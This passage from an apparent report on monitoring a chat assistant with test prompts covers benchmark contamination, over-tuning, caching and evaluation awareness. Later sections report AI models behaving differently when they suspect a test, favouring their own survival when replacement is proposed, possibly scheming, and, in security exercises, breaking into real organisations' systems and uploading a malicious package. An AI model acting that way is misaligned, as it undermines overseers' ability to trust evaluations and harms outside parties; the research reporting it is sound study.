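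The forecasts were much worse for six kinds of misbehaviour involving tools or long tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times those in the other categories. They also report an average error factor of only 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six, so the two figures can't be on the same scale. The finding that these forecasts were worse is therefore more reliable than the size of the gap. The gap is easy to explain, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

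The OpenAI comparison changes both the age and the source of the conversations, so it can't show how much of the extra error (2.44 versus 1.75) comes from each. The WildChat conversations are two or three years old, and they also come from different people. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble the heaviest users of Copilot, and that many of its later prompts come from automated jobs that reuse one template. By the end of their study period, 55% of WildChat tasks were requests to write text, compared with about 12% on Copilot.

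Other evidence suggests that who the users are and when they ask both matter. In Seegmiller and Preum's experiments, a change of users did more damage than a gap of some months. Williams and colleagues, however, found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed from that model to the next. Changes to the system prompt in those weeks may explain part of this, but they concluded that they should probably have used only the most recent traffic. The company with the chat assistant would therefore do best to take its prompts from its own users and replace those prompts often. But as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, even last week's conversations can't include requests for something that the new version will be the first to offer.

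## What happens when the same probes are used again and again?

The company with the chat assistant would have to replace its 200 prompts now and then even if its users never changed, because a set of prompts becomes less informative with use. The pass rate can rise without any benefit to users because the prompts enter the training data, engineers keep whichever changes do well on them, a cache returns a stored answer, or someone writes a rule for the known cases. Each of these makes the prompts fail less often than users' requests of the same type, and each leaves a different sign.

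### Prompts that enter the training data

Chat services log their conversations, and a company may train its next model on the logs. The test account sends each of the 200 prompts 720 times a month, which adds 144,000 conversations to the logs. Unless the company filters out that account, the next model may learn the answers to those prompts without getting better at anything else.

The clearest sign that a model has seen a test before is that it produces test material nobody gave it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models for this. Base models have had only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they receive. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. On HumanEval, a public set of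 programming problems, it reproduced 96% of the problems with their reference solutions, and in one of them it copied a typo, "examble".

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Average score on 20 tests | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

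ERNIE drops from first place to last. The scoring in the last column is strict, though, because a recited question earns no credit even if the model could have solved it anyway. Some scores may still be too high, since a model can have memorized an answer without reciting it.

Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks for *LeakScale* to measure how much prior exposure to the answers changes a score. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on a private list, so a model couldn't work it out by skill. One copy of a model trained on the answers to half of the tasks and a second copy on the answers to the other half, so each task could be compared with and without exposure. The copies that hadn't seen the answer scored about 25%, the same as guessing. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. All of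 this gain came from recall, but it varied too much to serve as a standard correction for other tests.

### Changes that engineers keep because they pass

A set of prompts can also mislead when no model has trained on it. Suppose the assistant passes 80% of a harder set of 200 prompts, and engineers try 20 changes to its instructions. Each one only changes which requests fail, so the true pass rate stays at 80%. Chance still moves each score by about 2.8 points, and the engineers keep the change with the best score.

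| Useless changes tried | Expected best score on the 200 prompts | Expected score of that version on new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 100 | 87% | 80% |

With 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the best-scoring of 20 useless changes would appear to gain less than two points. In practice, versions of the same assistant tend to fail on many of the same prompts, which also makes the false gain smaller.

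The problem gets worse when engineers use each result to decide what to try next, which statisticians call adaptive data analysis. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) show how severe it can become in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They simulated an analyst with 20,000 records, each consisting of 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by coin flip. Nothing can predict a coin flip, so every method has a true accuracy of 50%. The analyst puts half of the records in a training set and keeps the other half, the holdout set, for checking.

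The analyst looks for columns of numbers that seem related to the label, and keeps a column only if the relationship points the same way in both halves. With 10,000 columns, many will pass this seemingly careful check by luck. The analyst then combines the 500 strongest into one predictor, which scores over 63% on the holdout set but 50% on new records.

Picking the best of 10,000 useless predictors on a holdout set of that size would give a score of only about 52%. The analyst gets 63% by checking small pieces one at a time and combining the ones that score well by chance. Engineers do much the same when they adjust the assistant until a failed prompt passes, then move on to the next. Some of their adjustments will be real improvements, but the score on the same prompts can't show which.

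This kind of gain shrinks or disappears on new prompts of the same type, and it tends to grow with the number of changes tried. Unlike a model trained on the test, the assistant won't be able to recite the prompts.

Something similar has happened in public. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, the best would on average have scored about two standard errors above its true level. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same site.)

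### Stored answers

Some services save the reply to a request and return it when the same request comes again. The Claude Code cache described earlier instead stored a processed conversation, and the model still wrote a new reply. If the company keeps replies for a day, the model answers each of the 200 prompts once and the cache handles the next 23 runs. Only 6,000 of the month's 144,000 passes would involve the model. If each use also resets the expiry time, the hourly probes keep the saved replies from expiring, and the probes could go on passing after the model had stopped working.

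Stored replies are easy to recognise because they arrive unusually fast and match word for word, even at settings where the model would normally vary its wording. Adding a random reference number to each prompt forces a new reply. But if many users also get stored answers to common questions, the company should leave some prompts unchanged to test the cache, and score them separately.

### Rules written for the known cases

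Suppose a test prompt asks how to return a damaged lamp, and the assistant gets it wrong. An engineer adds the right answer to the assistant's instructions or trains the assistant on a few examples about lamps. The assistant now passes the test, but customers with damaged chairs still get the wrong answer. The sign of such a narrow fix is that the assistant does much worse on a close variant of the test prompt than on the prompt itself, or keeps applying a rule where it no longer fits.

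*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated two experiments that look for these signs in programming models. In the first, researchers slightly changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar tasks and updated the tests to match. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The changed tasks may be somewhat harder, which would explain part of the fall.

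The second experiment is harder to explain away. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A judge model found such unstated rules in Kimi-K3.1-Pro's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi-K3. In the original version of this experiment, by Schaeffer and Räuker, Kimi K3.1 kept following a hidden rule even after the researchers edited the task to contradict that rule.

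An outsider can't tell whether someone deliberately wrote those rules for the test or the test got into the training data. An operator can find out by searching its assistant's instructions and training examples for the probe cases.

### What new questions revealed about old tests

The obvious way to check for memorised answers is to test models on new questions of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a popular public set of school maths problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems without help from a language model. Several families of models scored up to 8% lower on the new set, but the leading models of the time scored about the same on both.

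The comparison depends on the new problems being no harder than the old ones, which the researchers tested in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. People solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 old ones. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B also did about equally well on both sets, and they can't have memorised GSM8k because they were trained only on data from before it existed.

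Zhang and colleagues suspect that the leading models had seen the old problems too, but were good enough at maths to solve new ones anyway. Even Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. A model that has memorised a test may therefore still have the skill, but its score can no longer measure that skill properly.

By 2026 the problem had reached a leading test of programming ability. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs from public software projects. A model gets the bug report and the code, and its fix must pass tests the model can't see. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

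The first is faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a specific function name that isn't in the bug report. The flawed tasks, about 82, make up 16% of the whole set. A model without inside knowledge could therefore hardly score much above 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

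The second reason is that models had been trained on the answers. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solution to each task and up to 15 turns to get another model to reproduce it. In some cases, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original repair or exact details of the task description. Gemini did so when given only the task's ID. The two problems make each other worse, because a test that rejects other correct repairs will still accept the original, which gives an advantage to a model that has memorized it.

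OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points this was worth. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer to an estimate by disguising the tasks. They reword the bug report, rename files and functions, and reorder and rewrite parts of the code without changing what the program does. The disguise lowered the pass rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On bugs newer than the models, the same disguise made the models take more steps but did not lower their pass rates. The drop on the old tasks therefore probably happened mostly because the disguise made them less familiar.

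SWE-bench Verified was still widely used, however. In October 2026, eight months after OpenAI dropped it, *TestJack* (2026) still called it "the de facto standard" for testing programming agents. People are reluctant to give up a test that lets them compare new results with old ones.

### Inconsistency can look like memorisation

A model can fail a reworded question without having memorised the original. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, in groups of four close variants. In one, the model sees a picture and must count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

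This result measures inconsistency rather than memorisation, since the researchers wrote new prompts and have published only about a fifth of them. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. These failure rates are also not typical of everyday requests, because the researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it in four tries.

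If the chat assistant passes an old prompt and fails a reworded one, it may be fitted to the old wording or just inconsistent. To find out which, the company should send the original and several variants many times each. The original will usually do better than its variants if the assistant has memorised it or engineers have tuned the assistant to that wording. If the assistant is just inconsistent, all the versions will fail at about the same rate.

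### Which remedies work against which problem

| Remedy | Prompts in training data | Changes kept because they pass | Stored answers | Rules for known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private set that engineers can't read | Helps if the company also filters its logs | Helps if engineers rarely see scores | No help | Helps |
| Expiry date | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No help | Limits the damage |
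| Reworded variants | Little help | Some help | Helps | Some help |
| Marker strings | Help if developers filter for them | No help | No help | No help |
| Fresh requests from users | Help | Help | Mostly help | Help |

A test set is hard to keep private because the questions have to be sent to the model. Zhang and colleagues had to send theirs to the companies whose models they were testing, so they held back a few extra problems in case the others leaked. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if open models got good enough at it, so that others could check the work.

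Keeping a test set private doesn't prevent over-tuning if engineers see a score after every change. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method that reveals as little as possible about the private set. It compares the scores on a working set and the private set, and returns the working score if the two are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the private score with random noise added. In the coin-flip experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

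That experiment used 10,000 records in each set and a threshold of four points. Two sets of 200 prompts with a true pass rate of 80% typically differ by about four points by chance, so the program would keep revealing private scores needlessly. A company with only a few hundred prompts could use a simpler rule, showing engineers the total score on the private set only before a release and never showing them which prompts failed.

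An expiry date for a set of probes works best if it depends on how many changes engineers have tested with the set, because over-tuning grows with that number. A set that has helped to choose among 100 versions in a week may need replacing sooner than one that has run unchanged for a year.

Rewording a probe is easy but doesn't stop a model from using a memorised answer. In Singh's experiment with the private list, exposure still raised scores by 3.2 to 10.3 points after rewording, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points after a deeper change to the task's structure. The right choice stayed the same in every version, so the model could still use what it had learned. Variants with different answers, such as a sum with new numbers, are better protection, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, they cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

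Writing entirely new questions seems to work better. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid one wrong option in multiple-choice questions and asked three leading models to fill it in, which is hard without having seen the question before. The models filled it in correctly much less often for newly generated questions than for those from existing tests.

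OpenAI recommends that researchers protect published tests with passwords and that developers filter out any training text containing a marker string. These precautions are sensible for a public file, but a marker in a probe on a live service could reveal that the probe is a test. It is better for the company to omit the marker and filter its logs by test account.

Fresh requests from users help with nearly everything in the table, although a common question may still have a stored answer. A model can still be over-tuned to such requests. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts from Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is a problem for a public leaderboard because readers take the ranking as a measure of general quality. But a company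 that tunes its assistant to its own users' requests may be giving them what they want, at least until those requests change.

### The cost of changing the questions

Replacing the prompts makes it harder to compare one month with the next. If the assistant passes 94% of June's prompts and 90% of July's, it may have become worse, or the July prompts may be harder.

The company can separate these explanations by reusing some of June's prompts in July. Suppose 40 of the 200 appear in both months. In June the assistant passes 90% of these and 95% of the other 160, for a total of 94%. In July it again passes 90% of the shared prompts, but only 90% of the 160 new ones. The new prompts are probably harder, since its pass rate on the shared prompts hasn't changed. If that rate had fallen about as much as the rate on the rest, a change in the assistant would be the more likely cause.

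This works only if the shared prompts haven't become too familiar. If engineers have tuned the assistant to them, it may still score 90% on them while getting worse at everything else, and the company will wrongly conclude that the new prompts are harder. Using each shared prompt in only two successive sets is safer, but errors then build up along the chain. If each monthly link is typically off by one point, independently of the others, a comparison across 12 links will typically be off by about 3.5 points.

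The company can also use a frozen copy of an old model to compare how hard the two sets are. If the model's training data are older than both sets and it receives them under the same conditions, any difference in its scores beyond chance must come from the questions. Zhang and colleagues applied the same logic in their check with GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B. The old model needs some ability at the task, because one that fails nearly everything can't show which set is harder.

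Some prompts should stay the same, so that a sudden failure points to a change in the system. For this purpose, it matters less whether the assistant has received them before, as long as the answers don't come from a cache. The company could keep 50 fixed prompts to detect sudden faults and use only the prompts it regularly replaces to estimate how well the assistant serves its users.

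## Can a model tell a probe from a user, and does it then behave differently?

Fresh prompts prevent over-familiarity, but a language model might still work out that a prompt it has never seen comes from a tester. Three claims about this are easy to confuse, and each needs its own evidence. A model may be able to tell tests from real use when asked to, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may consider whether it is being tested without being asked, while writing an ordinary reply. And it may behave differently when it concludes that a request is a test.

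Suppose the chat assistant takes 70% of the probes for tests, and 20% of users' requests of the same type. It fails 1% of the requests it takes for tests and 3% of the rest, so it fails 1.6% of probes and 2.6% of users' requests. The gap is (h − f)d, where h and f are the shares of probes and users' requests that the model takes for tests, and d is how much lower its failure rate is on requests it takes for tests. Here that is (70% − 20%) × 2 percentage points, or one percentage point. This gap belongs to the treatment term. It disappears if the model takes equal shares of probes and users' requests for tests, or if taking a request for a test doesn't change its reply.

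### What models can tell when asked

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can tell an evaluation from real use by asking it directly. It uses 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answers up to five questions about whether the conversation came from a test, and the share of "test" answers is the transcript's score.

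The researchers report the results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, so today's models probably score higher still.

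Part of that score may come from differences in transcript format rather than from recognising tests. About 76% of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56% of the real ones; the rest are sessions in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. A judge that labelled every chat a test and every tool session real would score 0.60.

Judges' scores also depend on which model wrote the replies. In a separate experiment, six models each produced transcripts based on real coding sessions, then judged all the transcripts, including their own. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in the scores. It should have explained none, because all of these transcripts represented real use. Every judge rated the transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Rewriting up to the last nine messages of each conversation with the judge's own model didn't remove the effect.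 If a study's real transcripts come from one family of models and its tests from another, a judge can therefore tell them apart by writing style alone. Li and colleagues found that this can change which models appear to be the most aware, and they recommend using real transcripts from the judge's own family.

The wording of the questions also matters. A fixed set understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so the researchers chose the best set for each model from a list of 20. Asking about tests may also make a model more suspicious. If its suspicion rises equally for every transcript, their order and the AUROC stay the same, but if it rises mainly for ambiguous real conversations, the AUROC falls. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming that it answers honestly, but nobody has tested that assumption.

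### The same tasks, real and simulated

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, matched the tasks in their tests to those in real use. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and they started from the institute's own Claude Code sessions. A language model summarised the task in each session. Another model then gave the same tasks to the model under test and simulated both the user and the computer's responses to commands. The researchers then showed models one real session and one simulated session and asked which was the test.

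Most models did worse than guessing at telling real sessions from simulated ones. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, which is roughly comparable to an AUROC of 0.62. When the researchers instead loaded a single session and asked about it afterwards, models labelled real and simulated sessions as tests about equally often. This suggests that models recognise many tests by what the tests ask for, and that a careful simulation of everyday work can be hard to tell from real use.

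The result comes from one organisation's coding sessions and from Claude models released in 2025, so it may not hold for newer models or other kinds of work. The institute also wrote scenarios in which a model helps an AI company with research and has a chance to sabotage it. Even in the simulation, models still recognised these as tests, often because the stakes were higher than in ordinary work.

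Souly and colleagues argue that suspicion caused by the task may be harmless if the same tasks come up in real use, because it would then arise there too. In the formula, h and f would both be high and the gap would stay small. Suspicion caused by an unrealistic setting is a bigger problem, since users' requests don't come with that setting. The company's 200 prompts arrive from an account with no history and no files, so they are far less disguised than the institute's simulations. (Replayed real conversations should be harder to recognise, and a model's guesses can also serve as a check on how realistic new probes are.)

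### Signs that a model is considering the question

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can search this text for mentions of a test. In the institute's research scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 36.3% of the time when it reasoned first, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so 17.1% of the time. Often the models mentioned a possible test, carried on with the task, and later reasoned as if the situation were real, so a mention doesn't mean the model concluded that it was being tested.

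OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) tracks such statements through one stage in the training of its o3 model. At several points, the company ran alignment evaluations, which test whether a model will deceive people or break rules. The share in which o3 identified an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no training on such tests. On evaluations of ability, the share stayed at zero, which is encouraging for an operator whose probes are ordinary questions. However, a broader kind of reasoning, about graders, hidden checks and rewards, increased on both kinds of evaluation.

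OpenAI also looked for this broader reasoning in real traffic. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with Codex, its coding assistant, and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. These rates suggest that models rarely write about being graded when they serve real users. Because the rates come from different models, they don't show whether the reasoning is more common in Codex or ChatGPT.

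These rates are lower limits, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Claude models.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

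An operator who only counted mentions would conclude that awareness had fallen by about four-fifths, even though the model's ability to recognise tests had more than tripled. OpenAI has a similar problem with o3. In one test that tempts a model to falsify records, o3 reasoned about oversight in 54.9% of runs at the end of that training stage and 2.7% at release, while its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight. Outside researchers often can't read the full reasoning, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, so they are likely to miss even more.

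### Looking for awareness inside the model

Researchers who can run a model themselves can train an activation classifier, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built one for each of six models that anyone can download. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between the paired prompts, then tested the resulting classifier on other prompts, some from published tests and some from WildChat.

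At the best layer, the classifier's AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models. Yet on a test of honesty, at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The classifier's score for a prompt was also only weakly correlated with whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was at most 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a classifier that used a random direction.

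One explanation is that models recognise a test without saying so. Another is that the classifier may be reacting to other differences between WildChat prompts and test questions, such as subject, style and length. Heidari and colleagues think their carefully matched pairs make the second explanation unlikely, but they did not record what the model recognised on each prompt.

Donnelly and colleagues tried to create such a record. They trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be an evaluation, and to keep both the symbol and any mention of tests out of its reasoning. With no further instructions, the symbol appeared on 90.8% of questions from a large multiple-choice exam and on 7.7% of WildChat prompts. It never appeared on one set of harmful requests written to test whether models refuse them. So the model seems to have recognised exam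 questions much more easily than safety tests, and it also mistook some real users' prompts for tests.

The researchers then tried to predict the symbol from the activations that came before it. They used ten activation classifiers and two other kinds of tool, all built without knowledge of what the symbol meant, and none reliably beat chance. This doesn't prove that the tools fail on ordinary models, because the researchers trained the model to produce the symbol, which may not exactly match the model's recognition. But the training was meant to make the problem easy. For now, an operator has no dependable way to measure h and f while a model is running.

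### Raising and lowering the awareness

To find out directly whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers alter that awareness and keep everything else the same. They do this by steering, which means finding a direction in the model's activations that separates "test" from "real use", then adding or subtracting it while the model writes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training, according to Li and colleagues. Anthropic reported an early experiment on this awareness in the model's 2025 system card (a report on its abilities and safety). When steered away from awareness of being tested, the model became more likely in some cases to take harmful actions in scenarios that offered a tempting opportunity. Its good behaviour in those tests therefore depended partly on something the steering removed.

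Other work from 2025 supports the same conclusion, but less consistently. Donnelly and colleagues describe experiments in which adding or removing statements about tests in a model's written reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. They also describe steering experiments in which the size and direction of the effect differed between models, with some becoming safer when they were more aware while others did not.

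*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether models favour their own survival when someone proposes to replace them, found a null result. Steering Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B away from awareness of being tested left its self-preservation score almost unchanged. Steering it towards awareness, however, lowered the score from 56.7% to 39.9% and raised the share of its reasoning that contained words about tests from 0.8% to 5.2%. Both results would make sense if the model hardly ever took these scenarios for tests, because there would be little awareness to remove, but adding some could still change its answers. In the formula, d would then be large and h close to zero, and the test would give a fair picture of real use.

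A broader 2025 study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), also found that most models changed little. It measured how much more often each model complied with requests under one set of conditions than under another. The difference exceeded one percentage point in only five models. An average over all 25 would hide those five, so an operator has to test the model it runs.

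Heidari and colleagues steered four of their six models. Pushing the activations towards "test" raised the average score for spoken awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way made little difference because the scores were already close to zero. At some settings, one model returned empty replies. The experiment shows that the direction they found affects how much a model talks about tests, but they didn't measure whether the steered models became safer or more accurate.

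### What else steering changes

In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found good evidence that steering changes behaviour directly, rather than through awareness. They compared sentences in which a model wrote about being tested with other sentences from the same reasoning, and picked the 5,000 neurons, each a single number inside the model, whose activity differed most between the two. Then, while the model wrote, they held each of these neurons at its average level in the other sentences.

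Mentions of a test fell from between 12.6% and 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the test, to at most 1.4%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons steady had little effect. But the model QwQ-32B also refused fewer harmful requests, even in runs where it had not mentioned a test. The loss of mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals.

About half of the drop came directly from losing a part of these neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusing, whether or not it suspects a test. When the researchers repeated the experiment but preserved that part, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests remained rare. The remaining 40% or so of the drop could reflect awareness that the model never wrote down, or some other side effect.

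This makes the earlier steering results harder to interpret. If refusals fall when researchers remove "awareness", the model may have been refusing because it suspected a test, or the researchers may have removed part of its ability to refuse. Feng and colleagues measured the split for only one model and one kind of behaviour, so we can't use their percentages to correct the results for Sonnet 4.5 or any other model. But I would treat the size of a steering effect as a poor estimate of d until someone rules out this kind of overlap.

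Nearly all of these experiments concern harmful requests, deception or self-preservation. They don't show whether a model summarises a document more carefully, or makes fewer mistakes in a recipe, when it suspects a test. Models have more reason to react to a question about sabotage than to one about damaged lamps, and o3 never identified any of its ability evaluations as an alignment test. The company should worry more about evaluation awareness if its probes check refusals than if they check accuracy.

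### Why would a model behave differently?

Researchers also disagree about why a model would behave differently in tests. One explanation is scheming, in which a model has goals that its developers don't want and hides them during tests to avoid being retrained. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes another explanation, sycophancy, which is the tendency to give people what they seem to want. A model might pick up what AI researchers hope to find and supply it.

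The first of three pieces of evidence from Baek and colleagues is that models remained suspicious even when their instructions said they were serving real users, and still called between 15% and 55% of conversations evaluations. A scheming model that suspects a test should behave well, yet models misbehave in experiments where they have supposedly left the test. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that this argument assumes a schemer always acts on its suspicions. A more cautious schemer might not trust its suspicions.

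They also looked at activity inside a model as it processed recorded replies from an earlier experiment, whose conversations were either monitored or private. Patterns associated with worrying about ratings were stronger for monitored conversations, at 0.07 compared with 0.04. Patterns associated with getting caught hardly differed, at 0.15 and 0.14. This fits sycophancy better than scheming, but the evidence is weak because the 0.03 difference is about as large as the figures' standard errors.

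Finally, Baek and colleagues trained four models to be more sycophantic. All four became better at recognising tests from the style of the writing, and the improvement was statistically significant for three. The models' misbehaviour on other tests increased by less than five percentage points. Sycophancy can therefore make a model more sensitive to tests even if it has no hidden goal. This makes sycophancy a plausible cause of the behaviour in the original experiments but doesn't show that it was the cause, and Baek and colleagues say that their results don't rule out scheming.

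Probes may mislead operators whichever side of this dispute is right, but the model's motive affects the direction of the error. A scheming model would look better in tests than in use, while a sycophantic one might look better or worse, depending on what it infers the tester wants. If it infers that a researcher wants a dramatic failure, it may produce one that users would never see.

### When a model takes real systems for a simulation

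A model may also behave worse in a test because it concludes that nothing there is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four incidents in which this reasoning, or something like it, led to real damage. In each, a Claude model was doing a security exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the internet open, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

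Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It said then that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, the company had concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite repeated evidence that it was not. Anthropic later showed this evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged that it was dealing with a real system in only 1% of its steps. It could recognise a real system, but during the task it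 explained the signs away.

Anthropic then restarted the model from just before it committed to the upload, and edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Adding a single line stating that the machine was live on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by that route, but in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated way to upload it. What a model writes about its situation can therefore change without its behaviour changing, which is another reason not to measure risk by mentions of tests.

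The other models reasoned differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was on a copy. It stopped attacking one target after it recognised a real company's name, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, it stopped within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

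Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to see how often models would take a severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every harmful run, the model had written, correctly this time, that at least part of its surroundings was fake. The rates may therefore overstate how often these models would harm systems they believed were real. The program running the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behaviour.

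For the company, an effect of this kind would make d negative. Suppose the assistant fails 3% of the requests it takes for tests and 1% of the others, the reverse of the earlier example, and still takes 70% of probes and 20% of users' requests for tests. Probes then fail 2.4% of the time and users' requests 1.4%, so the alarm at 2% goes off even though users' requests fail less often than probes. Users are still harmed when the assistant mistakes their requests for tests, since those requests account for 0.6 percentage points of their 1.4% failure rate.

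### Cars that recognised their emissions test

Volkswagen's diesel cars show how much a product's behavior in tests can differ from its behavior in normal use when engineers build test recognition into it. In 2013 a team at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagen models and drove them on ordinary American roads. The Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of harmful nitrogen oxides, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The same two cars passed when they were tested on rollers in a California state laboratory.

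| | Laboratory | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |

Ordinary driving is harder on an engine than a laboratory test, so we would expect some difference. But a diesel car from another manufacturer mostly stayed at or below the limit on the same kinds of road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators still measured high emissions afterward.

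In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some Volkswagen Group diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and how long the engine had been running. The cars ran their full emission controls during the test and reduced them on the road. The agency counted about 482,000 affected cars in the United States.

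For the cars, h in the earlier formula was close to one, f was close to zero and d was very large. Any evaluation awareness in a chat assistant is likely to be less clear-cut, since it would come from training rather than a written rule, and it might vary from one request to the next. The researchers in West Virginia found the gap by measuring the same cars in the laboratory and on the road, and didn't need to know how the cars detected the laboratory. The company could similarly send the same questions from its test account and from ordinary-looking accounts, with the history and files that users have, and compare how often the assistant fails.

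## How can probes be made to match real traffic, and how is the match checked?

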